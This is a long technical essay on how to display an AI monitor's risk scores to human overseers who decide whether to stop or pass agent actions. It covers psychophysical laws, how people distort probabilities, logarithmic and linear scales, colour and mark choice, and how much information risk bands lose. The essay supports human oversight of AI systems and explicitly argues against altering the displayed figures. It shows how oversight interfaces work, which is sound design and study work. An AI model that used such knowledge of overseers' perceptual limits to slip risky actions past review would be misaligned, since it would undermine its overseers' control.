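Gustav Fechner, a student of Weber's, wanted to get from the differences people notice to the strength of what they feel. He assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation, S. Under Weber's law, a small change in intensity then changes the sensation by

ΔS = c × ΔI / I,

where c is a constant. If the steps become infinitely small, this turns into dS = c × dI/I. Adding up the steps from I₀, the weakest intensity a person can detect, gives Fechner's law:

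S = c × ln(I / I₀).

Counting just noticeable differences gives the same result. With a Weber fraction of 5%, each one multiplies the intensity by 1.05, so it takes about 14 to double the intensity and about 47 to multiply it by ten, whatever the starting point.

Fechner's law depends on his assumption that all just noticeable differences feel equal, because he never measured how heavy the weights felt. Howard and Shankar (2016), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, note that Luce and Edwards showed in 1958 that Fechner's integration is valid only if Weber's law holds. They also point out that a logarithmic scale can't extend to zero, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. A logarithmic bar therefore can't show a risk of 0%.

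In the 1950s S. S. Stevens took a more direct approach and asked people to rate the strength of stimuli with numbers. The ratings followed a power law,

ψ = k × I^a,

where ψ is the rated strength, k is here just a scaling constant and the exponent a depends on the kind of stimulus. For the brightness of a small target a is about 0.33, so a light has to be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For electric shocks to the fingertips it is about 3.5. For the length of a line it is about 1, so a line twice as long looks about twice as long.

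The two laws disagree about what doubling a stimulus does. Under Fechner's law it adds a fixed amount to the sensation, while under Stevens's it multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor. Stevens thought his ratings refuted Fechner, but Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show that Weber's law and Stevens's can both be right. They assume that a stimulus s produces an internal response with mean μ(s) and random noise of standard deviation σ(s). Ratings reflect the mean. Sensitivity to small changes depends on how fast the mean rises compared with the noise:

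sensitivity = |μ′(s)| / σ(s).

Weber's law requires the slope of the mean response μ(s), divided by the noise, to be proportional to 1/s, where s is the stimulus intensity. Fechner's logarithmic mean with constant noise satisfies this because the slope of ln(s) is 1/s. A power law, μ(s) = s^a, also satisfies it if the noise is proportional to s^a, because the slope is a × s^(a−1), and dividing that by s^a gives a/s. Weber's law is therefore compatible with any of Stevens's exponents, provided the noise grows in proportion to the mean response. Zhou and colleagues extended the model to weak stimuli, where both laws fail, and successfully predicted people's ratings of several kinds of stimulus from measurements of sensitivity.

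Designers can't justify a logarithmic scale just by saying that perception is logarithmic, as they sometimes do, because sensing a bar's length is different from understanding the risk it represents. Weber's law doesn't show that perception is logarithmic, since it leaves open how the internal response grows with the stimulus. Even if Fechner was right that sensation grows logarithmically, an overseer may see at once that one bar is 50 pixels longer than another without realising that the risk is ten times as high. The printed figures "0.1%" and "1%" are easy to tell apart, but no law about the perception of light or weight predicts how seriously an overseer will take either figure.

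### How people read a probability

A common model of how people interpret probabilities is linear in log odds:

logit(perceived) = b + w × logit(shown).

Here logit(p) is the log odds of p. The intercept b raises or lowers every reading. The slope w is the reader's sensitivity to differences in p. At w = 1 and b = 0, the reader perceives each probability as stated, and at w = 0 they perceive all probabilities as the same. With a slope between 0 and 1, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

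Li and Steyvers used this model for their dots experiment. At the start, the average participant had an intercept b of 0.60 and a slope w of 0.69. When the display shows 50%, the log odds are 0, so only the intercept contributes and the model gives about 65%. When the display shows 1%, the log odds are −4.6. Multiplying by 0.69 gives −3.17, and adding 0.60 gives −2.57, or about 7%.

| Shown | Perceived, according to the model |
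|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 2.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 98% |

Everything in this table between 0 and 10% is an extrapolation, because the experiment showed confidence in steps of 10%. The intercept also measures trust that an AI is right, and there is no reason to expect the same value for a risk of harm. With an intercept of 0, a displayed 1% would feel like 4%. The standard deviation of the slope across people was 1.8, more than twice its average, so the average slope is a poor predictor of how any particular overseer will perceive a number.

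Such a distortion could still do a lot of damage in the example. If an overseer read risks this way and remembered that the threshold was 0.5%, even the safest actions would seem too risky, because their 0.02% risk would feel like 0.51%. The overseer would stop all 10,000 actions, and the loss would be 9,980 units a day instead of 1,180.

Drawing the threshold on the display would prevent this. The overseer would then compare two marks, and distorting both in the same way wouldn't change their order. A risk of 0.4% might feel like 3.9%, but a threshold of 0.5% would feel like 4.5%, so the overseer would correctly let the action pass.

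### Where the distortion comes from

In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people reported relative frequencies from a changing display. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. People are often better at telling proportions apart near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. The values 0.99 and 1 feel further apart than 0.50 and 0.51 (*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*).

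The intercept and slope determine the crossover point, p₀, where the perceived and shown probabilities are equal and a reader switches from overestimating to underestimating. *Probabilistic Inference* writes the model in terms of p₀. Setting the two probabilities equal in the equation above gives logit(p₀) = b/(1−w). For Li and Steyvers's starting values this is 1.94, so the average participant would overestimate probabilities below about 87%.

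The linear model describes the distortion without explaining it. The bounded log-odds model, which Zhang, Ren and Maloney proposed in 2020, adds a mechanism. It has four steps:

1. The mind converts the probability to log odds and cuts off anything outside a limited range.
2. It fits that range onto an internal scale of fixed length.
3. It mixes the result with a fixed anchor. The weight on the probability itself is 1/(1 + κV), where V is proportional to p(1−p) and κ is a constant for each person. The anchor therefore counts most near 50%.
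4. Random noise enters, and the mind converts the result back into a probability.

The cutoff in the first step could matter a great deal for rare harms. If an overseer's range went no lower than 1%, they would read both 0.02% and 0.4% as 1%. Changing the scale would not change what those numbers mean to that overseer, but they could still see which side of a marked threshold each number falls on.

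Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, explain the distortion as a sensible response to noise. In their model, a probability p produces an internal signal F(p) plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The person then combines the signal with a prior, meaning their expectation of which probabilities are common, and takes the average of the values that remain plausible. Precision at p is F′(p)/σ, so a steep F makes nearby probabilities easier to tell apart. Write J(p) for the square of this precision. When the noise is small and p is not too close to 0 or 1, the average error is approximately

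bias(p) ≈ d/dp [1/J(p)] + [1/J(p)] × d/dp [log prior(p)].

The first term pushes estimates away from regions of high precision, and the second pulls them towards probabilities the person expects. A third effect pushes estimates inwards near the ends of the scale, because nobody can guess below 0 or above 1.

If F is the log odds, its slope is 1/(p(1−p)), so precision is about 25 times as high at 1% as at 50%. The first term is then 2σ² × p(1−p)(1−2p), which is positive below 50% and negative above it. So a person who encodes probabilities as log odds and makes the best use of a noisy signal will overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, even if they consider all probabilities equally likely beforehand.

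Tong and colleagues tested the idea on existing data from 86 people who judged proportions of coloured dots, 75 who priced lotteries and 153 who chose between gambles. They estimated the shape of F from the data and found high precision near 0 and 1 in all three tasks. The resulting model predicted people's answers better than the bounded log-odds model in the two tasks where both applied. The evidence therefore favours extra precision at both ends, but it does not establish that the internal scale is exactly log odds.

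In a new experiment, researchers showed 26 people dot proportions that clustered around two values. Within one session, participants' estimates shifted towards those values but remained precise near 0 and 1. An overseer's expectations might adapt in the same way. After seeing thousands of actions rated at 0.02% risk, an overseer might perceive a 2.5% risk as lower than a newcomer would, although nobody has tested this with a monitor's scores.

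### Should the display correct for distortion?

A designer who knew how an overseer misreads probabilities could show a false figure that the overseer would misread as the true one. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a hypothetical loan manager with a slope of 0.5 and no intercept. The manager reads an 80% chance of repayment as 67%, so an algorithm would have to show 94% to make the manager think the chance is 80%. For a reader with Li and Steyvers's starting values, a display would have to show about 0.05% to convey a risk of 1%.

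Altering the displayed estimate to correct for how people read it is a bad idea for oversight. Readings vary between people and change with experience, so a correction that works for one overseer today could mislead another, or the same one next month. The false figure would also not match any count of past harms on the same screen. Overseers may also find out that the figure has been altered. Xu and Dean analyse a decision-maker who knows that an algorithm with different goals is steering them and responds strategically. They prove that the algorithm can then convey only a rough range containing the best decision, so the fine detail in the estimate is lost. Changing the scale is safer because the figure beside the mark can stay true.

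### When a logarithmic scale is efficient

Under some conditions, logarithmic spacing is the most efficient way to place a limited number of distinguishable levels. This is a better argument for logarithmic scales than the claim that perception is logarithmic. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2012) make it for the senses in *A framework for Bayesian optimality of psychophysical laws*, but a bar with 200 pixels also has a limited number of levels.

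Suppose the system has N levels, and let λ(s) be the share of them per unit of intensity near s. Neighbouring levels there are about 1/(Nλ(s)) apart. If what matters is relative error, meaning the error as a fraction of s, then the squared relative error is proportional to 1/(s²λ(s)²). Averaging this over p(s), the distribution of intensities in the world, and choosing λ to make the average as small as possible gives

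λ(s) ∝ (p(s) / s²)^(1/3).

If p(s) is proportional to 1/s, then λ(s) is too, which gives exactly logarithmic spacing. If p(s) falls as 1/s² instead, λ(s) falls as 1/s^(4/3), which is still fairly close to logarithmic. In *Why do we perceive logarithmically?*, Varshney and Sun (2013) therefore describe a logarithmic code as nearly optimal for any power-law distribution. It becomes optimal for every distribution if the system can compress its output before storing it, by giving common levels shorter codes. They applied the theory to recordings of rainforest mammals and of a man reading English sentences, and the predicted loudness scale was approximately logarithmic in both cases. They also note that night vision doesn't follow a logarithmic scale.

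The efficient-coding argument reaches a similar conclusion from a different goal, which is to transmit as much information as possible. This requires placing more levels where stimuli are more common. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the best code is logarithmic when the distribution is approximately 1/s, meaning that every tenfold range contains equally many cases. There is some evidence that the senses work this way. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) used measurements of the environment to predict how well people can tell stimuli apart, and was accurate for most of the attributes it examined. But this argument depends more heavily on the distribution. *Scaling of Perceptual Errors Can Predict the Shape of Neural Tuning Curves* (2013) likewise found Weber's law optimal only for power laws with one particular exponent.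 Howard and Shankar also object to the relative-error argument, because it assumes without explanation that relative error is what matters.

Maximising information would be the wrong goal for an overseer's display. In the running example, 9,000 of the 10,000 actions have a risk of 0.02%. A bar that allotted its length by frequency would use 180 of its 200 pixels for risks around 0.02%, where the overseer always lets the action pass.

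Relative error is closer to what an overseer needs, but it is also an incomplete measure. Reading 0.4% as 0.8% leads to a needless stop, while reading 40% as 80% does not change the decision, although the relative error is the same. The expected loss from a wrong decision also depends on the absolute probability. In the running example, letting an action pass instead of stopping it adds an average loss of 200p − 1 units, which is 4 units at 2.5% and 104 units at 52.5%. A logarithmic scale is useful here because the risks an overseer must distinguish are small and differ by large factors.

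A separate argument helps to choose between logarithmic and log-odds scales. In *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory*, van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2014) derive the logarithm from two requirements. The perceived change from y to x must stay the same if both are multiplied by the same factor, and the change from z to x must be consistent with the changes from z to y and from y to x. Together with some conditions on smoothness and direction, these requirements leave only q × log(x/y), where q is a constant, as the measure of perceived change. The first requirement matters most, because it already makes the perceived change depend only on the ratio of x to y. However, it can't hold for all probabilities, because doubling 60% would give 120%. Odds have no upper limit, so applying the same argument to them gives a log-odds scale.

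Log odds have another advantage for probabilities. The designer can show either the chance that an action is harmful or the chance that it is harmless, and switching between them only reverses a log-odds scale. On a logarithmic scale, switching also changes how far the mark moves. If the risk of harm drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mark on the example bar moves 50 pixels. If the bar showed the chance that the action is harmless, the same drop in risk would move the mark from 99% to 99.9%, which is a fifth of a pixel.

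### Do people understand logarithmic axes?

Even trained readers often misread logarithmic axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Menge and colleagues in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes and 93% correctly interpreted linear ones. Other studies it cites found similar difficulties among the general public and third- and fourth-year engineering students. The students did better when the axis had unevenly spaced tick marks between the main values, and had particular trouble with labels with negative exponents, such as 10⁻⁴.

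Sutherland and colleagues tested whether better design would help in two experiments with a total of 2,699 people in the UK. Participants either used a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, or read the same information as text. The likelihood categories ran from "less than 0.2%" to "greater than 25%", with each representing risks about five times as high as the one before. In the main test, participants answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks on these uneven scales, such as which of two flood risks a local government had reduced more.

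The first experiment, with 1,426 people, varied the shape of the cells. Making them larger towards the high-risk corner, to remind people that the steps grow, had little effect. People answered an average of 7.75 questions correctly with this design, 7.60 with a standard matrix and 7.21 with text.

The second experiment had 1,273 participants. Some saw categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times as large as the previous one. The average score was 7.61 with the labels from 1 to 5 and 10.39 with the labels from 1 to 625. Part of the gain came from questions asking how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer by comparing the labels. But most of the gain remained when the researchers left those questions out.

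The labels seem to have mattered far more than the picture. The text version with labels up to 625 and a separate key scored 10.91, slightly more than either matrix with the same labels and key. The larger numbers did make it a little harder to read off the level of a single risk, which the researchers suggest was because people were less familiar with them.

Even with the better labels, participants got about four questions in ten wrong. Most were members of the public with little experience of risk matrices, so an overseer who uses the same display every day may do better. The experiment didn't compare a logarithmic axis with a linear one, and its labels were relative sizes instead of probabilities. The equivalent for a risk display is to print the probabilities, such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. This follows Menge and colleagues' advice to label logarithmic axes with the original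 values, though very small percentages can also be hard to interpret.

People who misread a logarithmic axis as linear will misjudge differences as well as sizes. Suppose one safeguard lowers the risk of some actions from 50% to 40%, and another lowers the risk of other actions from 1% to 0.1%. For every 1,000 actions, the first prevents 100 harms and the second 9. On the logarithmic bar, the first moves the mark by 5 pixels and the second by 50, so an overseer who judges by distance will choose the second, even though it prevents fewer harms. On the linear bar, the marks move by 20 and 1.8 pixels, in proportion to the harms prevented.

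### Which scale to use, and how to label it

The right scale depends on which risks call for different decisions.

| Scale | When it fits | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 100% | The important risks are spread over the whole range, or the overseer compares numbers of expected harms | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% |
| Linear, cut off at a low value such as 5% | The threshold is low and everything beyond the cutoff gets the same decision | 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, "5% or more" |
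| Logarithmic | Small risks differ by large factors and need different responses | "0.01% or less", 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 100% |
| Log odds | Differences near 0 and near 100% both matter, and the overseers have training | 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 99%, 99.9% |

Designers often overlook the shortened linear bar. If it covers 0 to 5%, then 0.4% is at 16 pixels, the threshold at 20 and 2.5% at 100. The gap between 0.4% and 2.5% is 84 pixels, about twice that on the logarithmic bar, and the overseer doesn't have to understand logarithms. But 52.5% looks the same as 5%, and an overseer may take a full bar to mean that harm is certain, so the bar needs an arrow or a break at the right-hand end and the exact figure beside it. In the running example, the shortened bar is probably the best choice for an overseer who only has to stop or pass each action.

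The logarithmic bar is more attractive if the overseer also has to decide which of the 200 stopped actions to investigate first, because it keeps 2.5% and 52.5% well apart. It also works better when severity varies. If a harm is 9 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 10%. If it is 199 times as bad, the threshold is 0.5%, and if it is 9,999 times as bad, 0.01%. Unlike a linear bar, a logarithmic bar can show all three thresholds clearly, with a line that moves with the severity of the action. If some decisions depend on risks as low as 0.01%, the bar should start lower, perhaps at 0.001%.

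A log-odds scale suits specialists who combine evidence, because a given piece of evidence moves the mark by the same distance wherever the mark starts. Its labels should be probabilities, since few overseers will know that a log-odds of −4.6 means 1%. If only one end of the range matters, a logarithmic scale is simpler. For instance, a display of an AI system's reliability can plot the chance of error (1% or 0.1%) on a logarithmic scale instead of showing the chance of success (99% or 99.9%).

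Any of these scales should show the exact probability beside the mark and the action threshold as a line across the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the point halfway between 0.1% and 1% means about 0.32%, but an overseer could read it as 0.55%. To prevent this mistake, the scale also needs smaller tick marks at 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, and a short note such as "each main step is ten times the risk". The ends of the scale should stay the same from one case to the next. If the software rescales the bar to fit each day's actions, a mark in the middle could mean 0.3% on Monday and 3% on Tuesday.

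## Choosing the visual mark: position, length or colour

A display can show the same risk as the position of a dot on an axis, the length of a bar, the angle of a needle on a dial, the area of a circle, the lightness of a grey square, or a hue such as red or green. Researchers call these properties visual channels. The examples so far have used bars, which people read fairly accurately. But an overseer scanning a long queue also has to notice the worst cases, and bars are mediocre for that.

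### How accurately people read each channel

*Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) gives the best-known ranking, from most to least accurate: position on a common scale; position on scales that don't line up; length, direction and angle; area; volume and curvature; shading and colour saturation. Cleveland and McGill left out hue because it has no single natural order from small to large.

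They tested the top half of this ranking in two experiments. People looked at printed charts and estimated, without measuring, what percentage a smaller value was of a larger one. The first experiment compared bars or segments that shared a baseline, which people can judge by position, with segments of stacked bars that didn't, which they have to judge by length. The second compared bar charts with pie charts. Each analysis covered 51 people. Cleveland and McGill averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale, and converting their averages back gives these typical errors:

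| Experiment | Judgement | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First | Position | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| First | Length | 5 to 6.5 |
| Second | Position | 2 |
| Second | Angle | 4 |

Errors of more than about 16 points were over five times as common with length as with position, and over seven times as common with angle.

Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the first experiment online with 50 people per chart, and added pie charts and circles of different areas. People again judged position more accurately than length. They judged area less accurately than angle, but judged angle at least as accurately as length, contrary to theory. In another test, with rectangles, people made the largest errors when comparing two squares, perhaps because they were comparing the sides instead of the areas.

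In a list of risk scores, every bar should therefore start from the same left edge. Cleveland and McGill also recommend drawing a frame around each bar to show its maximum length. On the logarithmic bar in the previous section, risks of 52.5% and 81% were only just distinguishable, at 186 and 195 pixels. In a 200-pixel frame, the empty parts are 14 and 5 pixels long, and by Weber's law that difference is much easier to see.

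### Where the ranking breaks down

The classic experiments asked people to compare two values on a complete chart. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, instead showed 105 people single marks without axes or labels and asked for the value of each. The typical error, again converted back from a logarithmic measure, was about 9% of the full range for the angle of a line, 11% for the length of a centred line, 15% for saturation, 19% for area and 21% for lightness. People judged position along a line about as accurately as angle. The comparison somewhat favours length over colour, because people could measure length against the edge of the display but had no reference for colour.

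Angle probably did better here than in pie charts because a pie slice also changes in area. When Lee and colleagues varied the area of the tilted mark, the typical error for angle rose from 9% to 27%, close to the error from random answers. A dial with a needle is therefore a reasonable display if every dial is the same size. It still has the problem of scale, because the 0.5% action threshold on a linear half-circle dial is less than one degree from zero.

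Area makes small values look much larger than they are. Lee and colleagues found that the perceived size of a square grew roughly as its area to the power 0.42, so a square with 2.5% of the maximum area would look as if it had 21%. They suggest designers could use the exponent to correct for this, but Cleveland and McGill had argued against such corrections because the exponent varies from person to person. I think Cleveland and McGill are right, and a designer who uses bars doesn't need the correction anyway.

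The ranking changes again when people have to notice something quickly. Lee and colleagues showed people 20 marks for a tenth of a second, and half the time one of them was different. People answered correctly about 92% of the time when the odd mark differed in area, and did nearly as well with hue. Lightness was about 13 percentage points worse than hue. Length ranked below at least five other channels, even though people read it accurately. Participants knew which channel to watch and all the other marks were identical, so an odd mark will be harder to find on a busy screen.

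An overseer who opens an action to inspect it also has to remember what the rest of the queue looked like. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 49 students two, four or eight marks for three-quarters of a second, then had them redraw the marks from memory. The classic ranking of channels did not hold. With four marks, the chance that any channel would produce a smaller error than the one ranked just below it was between 50% and 56%, so the choice hardly mattered. The number of marks mattered much more, with a 71% chance that the error would be smaller with two marks than with eight. Showing fewer cases at once may therefore help an overseer more than changing how each one looks.

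People also differ in which type of chart they read most accurately. Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks of Ranking*, collected 1,200 judgements from each of 109 people. Bars were the most accurate on average, but an estimated 20 to 25% of people consistently do better with another chart, and fewer than 40% share the usual ranking of bars first and pies second. The expected differences between people (1.5 to 3 percentage points) were larger than those between pies, bubbles and stacked bars (1 to 1.5 points).

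A company that shows every overseer the same display should use bars or dots on a common axis, because people read these most accurately on average. Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, found that most results in this field have never been replicated, but other researchers have reproduced the advantage of position over length. Printing the number beside the mark also removes most of the reading error, whichever chart suits the overseer.

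### Counting the steps in a bar

How many different lengths can people tell apart in a bar? Suppose the Weber fraction, the smallest noticeable change as a share of the whole, is k. If the shortest bar is L_min, the next one that looks different is L_min × (1 + k), and after n steps the length is L_min × (1 + k)^n. Setting this equal to the longest bar, L_max, and solving for n gives

n = ln(L_max / L_min) / ln(1 + k).

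For a bar that runs from 10 to 200 pixels with a Weber fraction of 3%, the number of distinguishable steps is n = ln(20)/ln(1.03), or about 101. A real screen may show fewer, because a 3% step at 10 pixels is only a third of a pixel. If the screen draws only whole pixels, rounding each step up to the next pixel leaves 72 steps.

The result depends heavily on k:

| Weber fraction | Steps from 10 to 200 pixels, before rounding |
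|---|---|
| 1.7% | 178 |
| 3% | 101 |
| 5% | 61 |
| 8% | 39 |

The 3% figure for length is plausible but not established in the literature. Lee and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 8% for spatial and colour properties. The Oxford University Press textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* gives about one-sixtieth, or 1.7%, for judging the position of separated targets. These figures apply to flat displays. *The Visual Perception of Three-Dimensional Length* (Norman, Todd and colleagues, 1996) found that people need differences about ten times as large when lines point in various directions in depth, which is a good reason to avoid three-dimensional bars.

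A bigger problem is that Weber's law may not hold for bars that stand next to each other. Ono found that the law fails for lines that people see together, because they can check whether the ends line up (*Difference threshold for stimulus length under simultaneous and nonsimultaneous viewing conditions*, 1967). Lu, Lanir and colleagues had 28 people judge which of two bars in a ten-bar chart was taller (*Modeling Just Noticeable Differences in Charts*). The smallest difference they could see grew with the distance between the two bars and hardly depended on their height. If that difference is a fixed number of pixels, d, the number of distinguishable steps is (L_max − L_min)/d. For the same bar, this gives 95 steps if people need a difference of 2 pixels and 38 if they need 5. Sorting the bars by risk helps, because it puts the most similar ones side by side.

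Either way, a bar has plenty of steps for side-by-side comparison, though people can name far fewer levels from memory when they see one bar alone. The number of steps matters less than which risks they separate. On a 200-pixel linear bar from 0 to 100%, 10 pixels stand for 5%, so all 101 steps lie at 5% or above, where the overseer in the running example stops every action anyway.

### Colour scales

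Colour has three main properties: hue (red or blue), lightness (pale or dark) and saturation (vivid or greyish). Lightness and saturation have an obvious order, so a designer can use them to show amounts, although people read them imprecisely. Hue is better for separating categories.

On a perceptually uniform colour scale, equal steps in the data look like roughly equal steps in colour. Designers build these scales using colour spaces such as CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. CIELAB's lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The widely used viridis scale, for example, goes from dark purple through green to yellow and gets steadily lighter.

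Rainbow scales don't. A simple one made from pure screen colours has these lightness values:

| Point on the scale | Colour | CIELAB lightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Blue | 32 |
| 25% | Cyan | 91 |
| 50% | Green | 88 |
| 75% | Yellow | 97 |
| 100% | Red | 53 |

Someone judging by lightness would place the highest risk between the two lowest risks. Rainbow scales also change colour abruptly in some places and slowly in others, so viewers may see a boundary where the risk changes smoothly and miss a real difference elsewhere.

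A uniform colour scale still needs a suitable mapping from risk to colour. Suppose the colours cover 80 units of lightness. If they represent 0 to 100% linearly, risks of 0.4% and 2.5% differ by 1.7 units, which is very hard to see. If they represent 0.01% to 100% logarithmically, the same two risks differ by 16 units.

Small marks need larger colour differences than big ones, so a scale that works in a large legend may fail on a thin bar or a dot. *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design* (Szafir, 2017) measured how well people see colour differences on points, bars and lines of several sizes. The software tool d3-jnd estimates the smallest noticeable colour difference for a given mark size. According to its documentation, *Just-Noticeable Differences*, designers should treat the result only as a prediction, since conditions such as outdoor lighting can change it.

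Surrounding colours also affect how dark a mark looks. A grey square looks lighter on a dark background than on a pale one. If darker means riskier, an action at 2.5% will look safer among actions at 52.5% than among actions at 0.02%. Readers also make larger errors when two colour properties vary at once. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the typical error in reading saturation rose from 15% to 22% of the range when lightness also varied. A neutral gap around each coloured patch and a nearby legend should reduce these effects, and it is safest to use colour intensity for only one variable.

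### Red, amber and green

People read red as worse than amber, and amber as worse than green, because they have learned this order from traffic lights and warning signs. The hues themselves have no inherent order. The convention also varies, and on Chinese stock market displays red usually means that prices have risen.

Traffic-light colours tend to suggest a decision as well as a level of risk, because green means "go". This is useful if green changes to amber at the action threshold. If a designer instead puts the boundary at a round number such as 10%, the 180 actions at 2.5% in the running example will be green, and an overseer who follows the colours will let them all through.

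About 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have some form of red-green colour-vision deficiency. In a team of 20 men from this population, the chance that at least one has it is about 81%. A red and a green of similar lightness are the worst combination for people with the deficiency. Most of them can tell blue and orange apart more easily, particularly if one is clearly darker.

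Colour therefore needs a second cue, such as a word, a shape or a fixed position. Vertical traffic lights use position, with the red lamp always at the top. If the cue is a shape, it has to be distinctive. Lee and colleagues' participants spotted squares and triangles among circles fairly well, but detected hexagons at close to chance. A triangle would make a good warning symbol in a list of round dots, but a stop-sign octagon would probably be a poor one.

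### What people prefer and what they read accurately

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed app that would rate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. The residents saw mock-ups with a score of 72 out of 100, the label "high risk" and a margin of 10 points either way. When asked how they would like to see the score, 53.3% chose a colour band, 26.7% a number and 20.0% a descriptive label.

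With so few people, the 53.3% has a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 70%, and the true uncertainty is larger because they were not a random sample. The researchers also didn't test whether the colours helped anyone make better decisions. People may prefer colour and still read it badly, since lightness and saturation produced larger errors than length or angle in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Some residents also asked what "72/100 High Risk" meant. Changing the visual mark wouldn't make this clearer, because the score doesn't specify which event it refers to or how likely that event is. One suggestion was to combine numbers with colours. This seems sensible for overseers too, because colour can draw attention to a case and a number can show how large the risk is. It is still useful to ask people which display they prefer, because they may ignore one they dislike, but their preferences can't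 show which display they read accurately.

### Choosing a mark for the task

In the running example, a screen for the 200 stopped actions could show each one as a mark on a common logarithmic axis, with the probability printed beside it. The 20 actions at 52.5% could be orange triangles and the other 180 grey dots. If all 200 were orange, the 20 most dangerous would no longer stand out.

The best mark may depend on the manager's task. McColeman and colleagues cite earlier research in which colour intensity, which usually ranks near the bottom, was the best channel for judging averages. A grid of shaded squares may therefore suit a manager comparing the average risk of many agents, even though it would be a poor way to show one agent's risk.

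| Task | Main mark | What to add | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing many cases | Dots or bars on a common axis, sorted by risk | A line at the action threshold | Stacked bars, pies, circles of different areas |
| Reading one value | The printed probability | A framed bar with the threshold marked | Colour or area alone |
| Spotting an outlier at a glance | A distinctive hue or a larger mark, for a few cases only | A triangle or a word | Differences in length alone, several competing colours |
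| Comparing the averages of groups | Shaded squares on a uniform lightness scale | The average as a number | Rainbow scales |

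## Deciding how many risk levels to show

Many displays replace the probability with a band, such as low, medium or high. A band is quick to read and can directly indicate what the overseer should do, but it hides the differences between the cases inside it. Whether those differences matter depends on what the overseer has to decide. Information theory provides a measure of how much information a band leaves out, but that amount can be a poor guide to how much worse the overseer's decisions become.

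### Bits and mutual information

One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Each doubling of the alternatives adds a bit, so four need two bits and eight need three. A lopsided question needs less than one bit on average, because the answer is seldom a surprise. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

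The entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. In the running example, 0.2% of actions are harmful, so the entropy is only 0.0208 bits per action.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the score reduces that uncertainty:

I(harm; score) = h(base rate) − average of h(risk estimate).

| Risk estimate | Share of actions | h(p), in bits | Share × h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
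| 0.02% | 90% | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4% | 8% | 0.0376 | 0.0030 |
| 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.1687 | 0.0030 |
| 52.5% | 0.2% | 0.9982 | 0.0020 |

The last column adds up to 0.0105 bits, the uncertainty about harm that remains once the overseer knows the score. The four scores therefore provide 0.0208 − 0.0105 = 0.0103 bits of information about harm, which is about half of the initial uncertainty.

Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, prove that a single number, the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome given the whole input, keeps all the information the input contains about that outcome. A monitor only approximates that probability, so an overseer who reads the command may still find something the monitor missed.

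### What merging scores into bands loses

An action's score determines its band, so the band can't contain any information about harm that the score lacks. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else.

Merging scores loses information when it replaces different probabilities with their average. Suppose a display puts the 800 actions at 0.4% and the 180 at 2.5% into one band. The band's average risk is 0.79%, which has an entropy of 0.0662 bits. With separate scores, the average entropy of these 980 actions was 0.0617 bits. The entropy curve bends downwards, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. The two are equal only if the merged scores all represent the same risk.

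Tegmark and Wu show that a designer can make the information loss as small as they like by using enough well-placed, narrow bands, provided the risk doesn't vary too wildly with the score. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the loss with the best M bands is at most a constant divided by M². Doubling the number of bands therefore cuts this upper limit on the loss to a quarter.

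That guarantee means little for rare harms. The score in the example carries only 0.0103 bits, so a loss of 0.01 bits would remove nearly all its information. Bhatt and colleagues therefore study the share of the information that banding keeps. If the score carries I bits, a number of bands proportional to log(1/I) is always enough to keep a fixed share, and some scores need that many. Their theorem implies that for some scores carrying 0.0103 bits, even the best pair of bands keeps less than half the information. The theorem doesn't help in choosing the number of bands, because its constants are so conservative that guaranteeing half the information at this level would take nearly 700. The example's scores are much easier to band, and two bands can keep 77% of their information.

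Bhatt and colleagues also warn against the most natural pair of bands, which labels each case with its more likely outcome. When a score carries little information, these bands can be arbitrarily worse than the best pair. If the riskiest actions in the example were at 45% instead of 52.5%, a cut at 50% would put all 10,000 actions in the "probably harmless" band and keep no information.

### Bits kept and money lost

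An overseer who sees only an action's risk band must treat all actions in that band alike, so their best option is to act on the band's average risk. The table applies this rule with the usual threshold of 0.5%.

| What the display shows | Bits kept | Actions stopped | Daily loss |
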